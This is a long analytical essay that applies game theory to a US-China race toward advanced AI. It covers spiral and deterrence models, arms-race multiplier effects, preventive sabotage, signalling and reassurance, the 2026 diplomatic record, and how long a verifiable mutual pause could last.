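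A government deciding whether to pursue AI safety should count only the effects of its choice. Suppose an alarming accident makes Washington and Beijing more careful at the same time. Each government's caution would then be a good predictor of the other's, but neither would have caused the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of isolated twins in a prisoner's dilemma. If one twin cooperates, the other probably will too, but neither twin's cooperation causes the other's. Jeffrey's formula for expected utility counts such correlations. Causal decision theory leaves them out, so it is the better guide for a government that wants to know what a safety policy would achieve.

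### Adding the rival's reaction to the payoffs

The same reversal can happen with the payoffs from the worked example. The safety policy gives the state 0.746 against a cooperative rival and −0.016 against an adversarial one. Without the policy, the state gets 0.605 and −0.088. If the rival has a 30% chance of acting as an adversary without the policy, the state's expected payoff without it is 0.397. The state's expected payoff with the policy depends on how the rival reacts.

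| Effect of the policy on the rival | Chance of adversarial conduct | Payoff with the policy | Gain over no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures it | 10% | 0.669 | 0.272 |
| None | 30% | 0.517 | 0.120 |
| Invites aggression | 60% | 0.288 | −0.109 |

If choosing safety raises the chance that the rival acts adversarially from 30% to 60%, the state does better without the policy, by 0.397 to 0.288. The two choices break even when safety raises that chance to about 46%. If choosing safety makes the rival less hostile, the case for it is more than twice as strong as when the rival doesn't react.

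Even a small change in the rival's behavior matters, because the state's payoff depends heavily on whether the rival is cooperative or adversarial. With the policy in place, the state's payoff is 0.76 higher against a cooperative rival than against an adversarial one. A ten-percentage-point change in the chance of adversarial conduct therefore changes the state's expected payoff by 0.076, more than the 0.071 the policy gains against an adversary.

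Reassurance can also make a policy worthwhile when it fails the dominance test. Suppose a more drastic policy brings the same improvement in safety but cuts P from 0.50 to 0.35, a fall of 30%. Against an adversary, the state can accept a fall of only 19%. If the state thinks adversarial conduct is 70% likely whatever it does, the policy lowers its expected payoff from 0.120 to 0.096. But if the policy reduces that likelihood to 67%, the state's expected payoff is slightly higher with the policy than without it.

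A state can repair the dominance test by sorting rivals according to how they would respond, which its own choice can't alter.

| Rival | Payoff without the policy | Payoff with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative whatever the state does | 0.605 | 0.746 |
| Adversarial whatever the state does | −0.088 | −0.016 |
| Fearful: adversarial unless reassured | −0.088 | 0.746 |
| Opportunist: cooperative until it sees a chance to exploit restraint | 0.605 | −0.016 |

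The policy is better against the first three and much worse against the opportunist, so it isn't dominant. The state gains about 0.83 from it against the fearful rival and loses about 0.62 against the opportunist. Safety is therefore the better choice if a fearful rival is at least three-quarters as likely as an opportunist, and any chance of a rival that doesn't react strengthens the case. These figures assume that a frightened government would do as much harm with a lead as an inherently aggressive one. If it would do less, the state would gain less by reassuring it.

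### Spirals and deterrence

Political scientists have argued for decades about which of the last two rivals is more common. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that fearful rivals arise from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. Between the world wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. But the navy that Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade. Similarly, a state that speeds up its AI programme only to avoid being dominated can look to its rival as though it is seeking domination.

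MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's work, describes how this can escalate. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another and expects it to behave better. The other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first concludes that it was too lenient and punishes it more, until two states with minor differences are close to war. This happens partly because governments underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks and assume that the other side knows they were forced into it. They therefore mistake hostility they provoked for malice.

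In the deterrence model, a state errs by making concessions. It expects gratitude, but its rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and may go far enough to start a war. This kind of rival is the opportunist, and racing is safer than restraint against it.

The handout lists conditions that favour each model. Standing firm is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will read any concession as weakness. Conceding is more dangerous when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when it can use what it gains to take more. The last condition fits a lead in AI unusually well, since a state can use better AI to speed up its research. The deterrence model is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to testing rules, which give the rival nothing it has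 demanded and almost no time to catch up.

Much also depends on how badly a state would suffer if its rival exploited its restraint. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that could withstand being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would still be safe enough if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Similarly, an American government with a two-year lead in AI could watch how China responded to a slowdown and then change course, but one with a six-week lead might find out too late.

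Analysts can also overlook the possibility that both sides would hold back. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 about railways towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone and both built, and it favoured building. It left out the case in which neither built.

Recent scholarship hasn't settled the argument. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete because of it, which leaves little room for reassurance. Firmness also has limits, because a state that faces several possible challengers may need to save its resources for the most important ones (Treisman 2004). In Treisman's model, appeasement is the only equilibrium for such a state when fighting is very costly, or when the stakes are either high or low.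 He contrasts Imperial Britain, which appeased successfully, with Spain under Philip IV, which tried and failed to build a reputation for toughness.

A safety policy differs from most concessions in that the rival has a direct interest in it, since the rival will have to live with the state's AI if the state wins the race. Suppose the rival sees the state as an adversary, with the same W of 1.5 and C of 2 that the state assigns to an adversarial rival. When the state raises the safety of its own system from 0.85 to 0.95, the rival's payoff from losing rises from −0.725 to −0.575. The rival then has slightly less to fear from defeat and slightly less reason to cut corners or attack. This works only if the rival can see the improvement, believes it is real, and would not prefer a catastrophe to a safe victory by the state.

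### How fear spreads between states that want restraint

Two governments can end up in an arms race even if both almost certainly want to avoid one. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two players who decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Nearly every type's first choice is for neither side to arm, but it would arm if it expected the other to. A few types arm whatever they expect. Under certain conditions, an arms race happens with probability one in the only equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström (2001), in an earlier version, attribute this to a "multiplier effect".

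This example uses invented numbers to show how the effect works. Suppose each government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that government knows it. A government that arms alone gains 0.05 minus its cost. One that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses 1.2. If both arm, each loses only its own cost, and if neither does, both get 0. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.05 will arm whatever they expect their rival to do. The other 95% would most prefer that neither side arm.

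A government whose cost of arming is 0.10 would hold back if it were sure its rival would not arm, but there is a 5% chance that the rival will arm regardless. The expected benefit of arming is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.2, or about 0.11, which is more than the cost, so this government arms too. So does every other government with a cost below 0.11, so the chance of facing an armed rival is at least 11%. Governments with costs of up to 0.17 now have reason to arm, and the chance rises to 17%. Repeating the calculation raises it to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%.

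No government in this example changes its preferences or misjudges the odds. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception and treat the "tragic" spirals of real security competition separately. The spiral in this example is tragic because a more accurate estimate of how many governments are committed to arming would not stop it. A state could be 95% sure that its rival prefers mutual restraint and still be right to expect an arms race.

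The chain reaction continues only if some governments at every step are almost willing to arm. If the 95% all had arming costs between 0.5 and 1, a 5% chance of facing an armed rival would not lead any of them to arm, and mutual restraint could survive. Making states less vulnerable also helps. If the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the original chain would stop at 20%. For two states building AI, this suggests reducing the harm the loser of the race would suffer. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talks can bring the chance of a race close to zero if committed types are rare enough.

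Fear can have the opposite effect in a game of chicken, where a player that expects its rival to press on does better to swerve. Baliga and Sjöström extend their analysis to such games in a later paper. So whether fear of the rival encourages racing depends on which game the states are in. If both states believed that a second racer would make catastrophe nearly certain, each might hold back because it expected the other to race.

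### Preventive attack and sabotage

A rival that expects to lose a race can also try to stop it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumption that usually motivates the race: the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, an American project threatens the survival of China and Russia, since it could remove their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Either might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping that the United States would not risk a nuclear war in response. The paper cites a war game about the AI race in which states that fell behind regularly started military conflicts.

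They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep its progress secret, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might believe it could still win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. China could also erase the American lead by stealing the project's results, and if it couldn't steal them, it would have more reason to attack.

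Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and restraint alone at 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. But they also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build. The 20% is a prediction of how China would behave if the United States held back. If a verified agreement lowered it to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back too.

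The military assumption is open to dispute. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. Nobody could rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, one state's lead in AI gives its rival much less reason to attack, and W is also smaller than in the worked example. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still strike.

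Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement known as mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to gain AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to lower the payoff from racing so far that neither side tries. This requires each state to be able to tell when the other is close to a dangerous breakthrough, and to stop it without starting a wider war. Sabotage is also harder to deter than open attack. Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might never be traced to a culprit, which weakens any threat to retaliate. A state could therefore be tempted to sabotage its rival well before any breakthrough.

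Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that states can give in to this temptation. In Root's first model, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides sabotage each other in equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because, according to Jervis, indefinite repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a trust game. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root's models include dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

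The risk of attack can outweigh the other effects of a safety policy. If an attack would leave the state with a payoff of −1, each ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of an attack lowers the state's expected payoff against an adversary by about 0.10, compared with the 0.071 that the policy adds. But a rival attacks to stop the state from getting ahead, so testing rules that barely affect the state's lead are unlikely to change whether the rival attacks. A slowdown might, if the rival could see it. Securing data centres helps by making sabotage less likely to succeed.

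### Sharing safety methods with a rival

A state can give its rival safety methods without giving up its own progress. Mueller counts agreements to share technology among the inducements that could make a rival prefer the status quo to an attack. Sharing also makes the rival's AI less dangerous. In the worked example, methods that raised a self-destructive rival's safety from 0.60 to 0.65 gained the state 0.07, on top of what it gained from using them itself. Sharing is risky because the same methods also help the rival move faster. Work that keeps an AI agent within its instructions makes it more useful, and a rival that spends less time fixing unreliable systems has more time to improve them.

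The payoff formula shows how much extra speed the state can tolerate. Suppose the state already has the safety policy, which does not slow it down, and has a 50% chance of winning.

| Rival | Rival's safety before and after sharing | Value of losing to it, before and after | Lowest P at which sharing still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructive | 0.60 to 0.65 | −0.32 to −0.18 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial | 0.85 to 0.90 | −0.725 to −0.65 | 0.475 |

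The state can give up almost seven percentage points of P to the self-destructive rival but only two and a half to the adversary, because an adversary's victory is still bad for the state even if the adversary's AI is safe. A state that is unsure which of the two it faces can still share methods that lower P by less than two and a half points. The safest to share are those that do little for performance, such as tests for dangerous abilities or ways to stop a system from copying itself.

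Safer technology can also tempt a rival to use it. In the build-or-stop game, where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state prefers to build alone only if the risk of doom is below 10%. If the risk is 12%, building alone is worth −0.2, less than the 0 each state gets if nobody builds, so two states that trust each other will both hold back. If one shares research that cuts the risk to 8%, building alone becomes worth 0.2. This turns the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma and raises the chance of doom from zero to 8%.

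This objection applies only if the rival would otherwise hold back. If both states are already building, sharing cuts the risk from 12% to 8%. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when the rival will race anyway and is careless about it. When mutual restraint is still possible, a state should be more cautious about research that makes superintelligence look safe enough to attempt.

### What players did in race experiments

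No one has observed how states react to each other's superintelligence programmes. The closest experimental evidence comes from games played by people and AI models. Domingos and Han asked volunteers to play the two-company race, in which unsafe moves bring faster progress but can make the winner lose everything. The chance of that loss is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser always keeps its smaller earnings.

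An evolutionary model of the game predicts that players will choose the unsafe move 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%. Domingos and Han compared these two conditions, as they had planned before collecting their data, and found no clear difference between them. In further analysis, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so or if they were behind in the race. Their first move also predicted their later ones.

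*Humans Are More Diverse* compares the volunteers with seven AI models, using 340 complete human records and 60 from each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The AI models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In a statistical model that predicts the human choices, the opponent's last move has 48% of the weight. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 is 51%. But GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap in progress, and those of two Gemini models depended most on the level of risk.

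The AI players' reactions also changed easily. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved like the human volunteers when it had no special instructions, choosing the unsafe move 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers told it that it represented an executive with a taste for risk, the pattern reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. If a government used such models to simulate its rival, the results might reflect its choice of model more than the rival's behavior.

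The human results are more useful, and they fit the fearful rival better than the opportunist. People tended to match the other player's caution or risk, while an opportunist would have answered caution with risk. Players who were behind were more reckless, which suggests that a state that pulls further ahead could make its rival less careful. But these links come from exploratory analysis and don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. The game also leaves out much of what makes the choice hard for a state. Players saw every move after each round, whereas governments hide their programmes. A player's unsafe moves could wipe out only that player's own winnings, so nobody had to fear a catastrophe caused by the other side. Losing meant missing a prize instead of falling under a rival's control.

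## Estimating a rival's intentions from its words, conduct and signals

A state can ignore its rival's motives only if its policy is best against every type of rival and does not change how the rival behaves. Slower policies often don't meet both conditions. In the worked example, a policy that improves safety but cuts P from 0.50 to 0.35 raises the state's expected payoff only if the rival is at least 42% likely to be cooperative. A government that estimates that probability at 30% should reject the policy, but new evidence about the rival could reverse that decision.

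### Updating on a signal

Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be cooperative or adversarial. It then sees a signal that cooperative rivals send 80% of the time and adversarial rivals send 40% of the time. Out of 100 rivals of each type, 80 cooperative and 40 adversarial ones would send the signal. Of those 120 senders, 80 are cooperative, so the state should now put the probability that its rival is cooperative at two thirds.

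This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. The state multiplies its prior odds that the rival is cooperative by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a cooperative rival is to send the signal than an adversarial one. Here the ratio is 2, so even odds become 2 to 1. The same signal would raise a prior of 30% to 46%, enough to make the slower policy worthwhile. Silence would lower an even prior to 25%, because only 20 of the cooperative rivals would fail to send the signal, compared with 60 of the adversarial ones.

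If a government gives up nothing by making a statement, and both types are equally likely to make it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior does not change. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. When 95 of 100 cooperative governments and 95 of 100 adversarial ones declare peaceful aims, half of those making the declaration are adversarial, just as before. An adversary has reason to make the declaration too, because it gains from being trusted. Two independent signals, each with a ratio of 2, would raise an even prior to 80%, but ten speeches that repeat one official line are little more informative than one.

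Safety work can show that a government is careful without showing that it is friendly, because even an adversary wants to keep control of its own AI. The payoff formula separates the two traits, with a rival's hostility affecting W and its carelessness affecting r. This is a problem for the three-case argument. If a safety policy is best for a state whatever its rival is like, a hostile government would adopt it too, so the policy is poor evidence of good intentions. American testing rules might persuade Beijing that an American system was less likely to run out of control, but Beijing would learn little from them about what Washington would do with a lead.

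### Building trust by taking small risks

A signal is convincing only if an adversary would rather not send it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states would. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a later version of the theory, in which two states play the same game twice and each knows only its own type.

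| State's type | Both cooperate | It defects alone | Both defect | It cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If two states played only once, a cooperative state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival was also cooperative before it cooperated. Kydd adds an earlier round with different stakes. Suppose each state thinks the other is only 20% likely to be cooperative. With these payoffs, cooperative states will cooperate in the first round and adversarial ones will not, as long as the first round's stakes are between 40% and 67% of the second's. The first round then reveals each state's type, so two cooperative states can trust each other in the second, when the stakes are higher.

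When the early stakes are below 40%, an adversary does better to cooperate at first and later exploit the trust it has won. Above 67%, cooperating early is too risky for a cooperative state. Some suitable range exists however little the states trust each other, but it narrows as trust falls, and at 10% trust it runs only from 20% to 25%. The method works because both types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, while only the adversary gives up a gain by not exploiting its rival.

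The standard historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who unilaterally withdrew forces from Europe in the late 1980s. An expansionist Soviet leader would not have done this, and the withdrawals eventually persuaded even suspicious Americans that Gorbachev was not one.

When Yoder and Haynes tested the theory in a laboratory, moderate stakes did help cooperative players recognise each other. But the players cooperated far less often than the theory predicts and remained unsure of each other even after the most credible signals. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in theory it only means that players should start with smaller steps.

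Delaying a release by a few days for testing is probably too small a step to distinguish the two types of government, and a one-year unilateral pause is too risky. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors might fall between them. A harder problem is that the first step must be sized in proportion to the final stakes. If AI eventually offers one country permanent dominance, there may be no early concession worth 40% of that, and a patient adversary could make every concession asked of it.

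### Promising not to use a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this restraint, although it does not require slower development. The main obstacle they identify is patience of this kind. They sort possible signals by when a state incurs a loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss, and they add measures that remove the option of attack.

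| Measure | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a promise costs the state something | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Nobody may be able to punish a dominant state |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | The expense of building a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Installment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | The expense of maintaining that base | An aggressive state would pay it too |
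| Reducible cost | The state pays now and gets its money back by keeping its promise | AI chips kept in a country that could seize them | A dominant state might take them back by force |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The state makes an attack impossible | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Other states need proof that no unrestricted weapons exist |

Their model shows why sunk costs fail. A leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival can start a preventive war first. Suppose the leader would lose 1 from that war, and that an aggressive leader would gain 5 by using its advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing. To avoid the war, a restrained leader would sacrifice up to 1 and an aggressive leader up to 6. The aggressive leader will therefore copy any sacrifice the restrained one is willing to make. This reverses Kydd's condition, because the untrustworthy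 state will sacrifice more for its rival's trust. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work without revealing anything about the leader's motives. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 5, even an aggressive leader will keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. Making the penalty large enough is difficult, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and a country that dominates the others may not care about its reputation among them.

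A change of leader is a separate problem, which Patell and Guest call type shift. Even if the rival is certain that the state's current leader is restrained, it may expect the next one to be aggressive. In their model, the rival refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being attacked later. If a later attack would do the rival ten times as much harm as war, it will accept at most a 10% chance. In Shenzhen, Donald Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

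Foreclosure guarantees can also fail. A new government could order unrestricted weapons, and an AI system that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. A harmless system's scientific work could produce inventions that people turn into weapons.

Domestic law could make a promise last longer than one president, but its wording would have to cover attacks by AI-derived weapons. Patell and Guest consider requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. One earlier bill of this kind covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A swift attack by AI-derived weapons might meet neither condition.

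These difficulties are greatest when a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that Washington wants to use it. A real government would doubt both. Suppose Beijing saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, a 60% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to attack. The overall chance of an American attack would be 15%. If American measures lowered only the last figure, from 50% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 9%. That is below the 10% at which war becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, so an imperfect signal can prevent a war.

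### Evidence about China

Much of the public evidence about China consists of statements. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's appeal in Shenzhen for AI that "always remains under human control". Either type of government could make this appeal, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Statements about dangers inside China are slightly better evidence, though mainly of how careful its government is. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. The Bulgarian news report *Китай отговори* (Vesti.bg) adds that the minister, Chen Yixin, had warned of threats to political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. It also reports that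 China has built strict domestic controls on AI into its cybersecurity law, but that its leaders treat those controls as separate from international competition and remain reluctant to accept outside limits.

A careful government is more likely than a reckless one to impose such regulations, but many of them concern what AI systems may say in public. A developer can comply with those and still build a system that nobody can control. However, a ruling party that fears losing political control has its own reasons to fear an AI that escapes human control. The regulations are therefore some evidence that the rival is not the self-destructive type, but almost no evidence that it is not the adversarial type.

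China's response to calls for a slowdown is harder to interpret. In September the foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a reply to company leaders who wanted to slow development. Castillo and Chan present it as a reply to Dario Amodei's call for the United States to restrict China's AI capabilities. Amodei had asked for both in the same essay. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, dismissed his proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A cooperative government might accept a slowdown and still reject a plan to keep China permanently behind. The refusal is therefore evidence against China's being cooperative, but weaker evidence than if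 China had refused a slowdown that Washington offered on equal terms.

Heavy investment in AI is also an ambiguous signal, because a government that only wanted growth, or feared American dominance, would spend heavily too. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes AI as central to the plan. Evidence that the state was concentrating its scarce chips on a secret superintelligence project would reveal far more about its intentions than its total spending does. Rendall and colleagues saw no sign that China was determined to build superintelligence first.

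Safety frameworks and model evaluations come mostly from companies, so they are better evidence about r than about W, because companies build the systems but governments decide how to use a lead. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so a careless company might publish one as readily as a careful company would. A framework is better evidence when the company gives something up to follow it, as Moonshot did when it accepted a weaker hacking score. That choice is almost no evidence of Beijing's aims unless the government ordered it. Likewise, a developer reveals more by delaying a release because of a bad test result than by publishing a good one.

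China has reason to hold talks with Washington whether it is a partner or an adversary. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence* (War on the Rocks) points out that the September agreements have no means of verification or enforcement and do not limit either side's AI development. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably value what they learn about the United States, and an adversary would want that information at least as much as a partner would.

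The talks could become more informative. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A government that handed over tests revealing weaknesses in its own systems would take a small risk of the kind Kydd describes. In November, however, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

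### American conduct as Beijing would read it

A Chinese analyst would find American intentions no easier to judge. Castillo and Chan report that Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Such remarks are more likely from a government that wants dominance, but a president who feared losing or wanted to please investors might also make them.

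The chip restrictions of 16 November are better evidence than the speeches, since they cost American companies sales. They limit Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The United States would want such limits whether it sought domination, feared China, or was trying to gain enough of a lead to slow down safely. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, but Beijing cannot tell whether a lead is meant for defence or attack.

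Washington still lets China buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. A government determined to keep China weak would be less likely to allow this. This is limited evidence, because Nvidia profits from the sales and Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips while it builds up its own industry.

Beijing also has to decide how much it can infer about the American government from American companies. Amodei called for a slowdown, but Trump played down such calls the next day, so the proposal was poor evidence of official policy. A Chinese analyst might still see it as official policy. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, and the Pentagon has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If Beijing sees the companies as arms of the state, a company's call for safety combined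 with tighter export controls will look like a government plan to hold China back.

The table below puts rough numbers on these judgements. They are not measurements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence from 2026 | Chance that a cooperative government would do this | Chance that an adversarial one would | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** calls for human control of AI | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
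| Rejects Amodei's proposals | 70% | 85% | 0.82 |
| Makes AI central to its five-year plan | 90% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Joins talks without verification | 90% | 80% | 1.13 |
| **The United States** speaks of winning the race | 70% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Opposes global rules | 60% | 85% | 0.71 |
| Tightens access to chips | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Still licenses the H200 | 70% | 50% | 1.40 |
| Joins talks without verification | 90% | 80% | 1.13 |

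With these figures, if both governments began at 50%, Washington would end up 47% confident that China was cooperative, and Beijing would end up 37% confident that the United States was. All the evidence about either country combined moves the estimate less than the single signal in the opening example. Even this overstates the change, because the items overlap. For example, a president who speaks of winning is also likely to oppose global rules. The public record of 2026 therefore leaves both governments close to where they started, and an analyst who is 90% sure of either country's intentions must have relied mainly on a strong prior or on secret intelligence.

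### What verification can replace

It is often easier to find out what a rival is doing than what it wants. Verification means checking that a rival is keeping an agreement, for example by counting its chips and auditing its data centres. A state that can detect a violation in time to respond needs to know much less about the rival's motives. An opportunist has nothing to gain by cheating if it expects the state to notice and resume its own programme before the opportunist can benefit, so it will behave as a cooperative rival would.

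Inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems they know about obey the limits and that no secret ones exist. Patell and Guest regard both as difficult. Proving that a country has no hidden data centre may require intrusive searches, and a government may refuse to show foreign inspectors its most advanced work.

Speed matters as much as accuracy when a state assesses a rival. Gan notes that a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty distinguished collecting information from judging its significance and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the same idea to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), asking how long a country would have to react if its rival secretly broke a mutual pause. This period is called the response window.

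### How long a leader can pause alone

The model begins with a leader that stops without any agreement. Its follower is six months behind and makes 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's advances, which economists call diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower draws near. The follower's own research has to cover the last stretch. If that research runs at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month and the initial gap is G, then the follower catches up in

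ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. In the full model, where progress accelerates, this takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

The leader can therefore pause alone for at most a year before it falls behind. Spending that year on safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, provided that the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes. If the leader protected its research well enough to halve the rate of diffusion, it could pause for about 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 18%.

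### How long an agreement can last

A 12-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27%, about the same as a unilateral pause. A mutual pause can last longer, though, and the chance falls to 7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. However, if the follower's programme still has to run to completion after the leader finishes, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

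The agreement weakens even if both countries obey it. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's main scenario, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. The gap in ability stays the same, but the response window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

Gan assumes that both countries would cheat if nobody were watching. In the main example, each gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats without a response gets 3.2, while its waiting rival gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating is unprofitable once the chance of timely discovery reaches

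(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 32%.

Inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat, but they must reach it within a shrinking window, which makes monitoring steadily more expensive. At the start, after paying for monitoring, each country gets a payoff of 1.64, compared with 1 from racing. That payoff falls to 1.04 by month 18 and 0.70 by month 24. The countries would stop paying for monitoring at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months.

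| Change to the main example | Last month at which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Two months needed to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement from the start |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The last row shows the benefit of including safety research in the agreement. If the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research, instead of learning half as fast, and inspectors can confirm that it does, the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan reduces the risk in the example by the same proportion, which raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement lasts almost seven months longer. The benefit remains as long as checking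 the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

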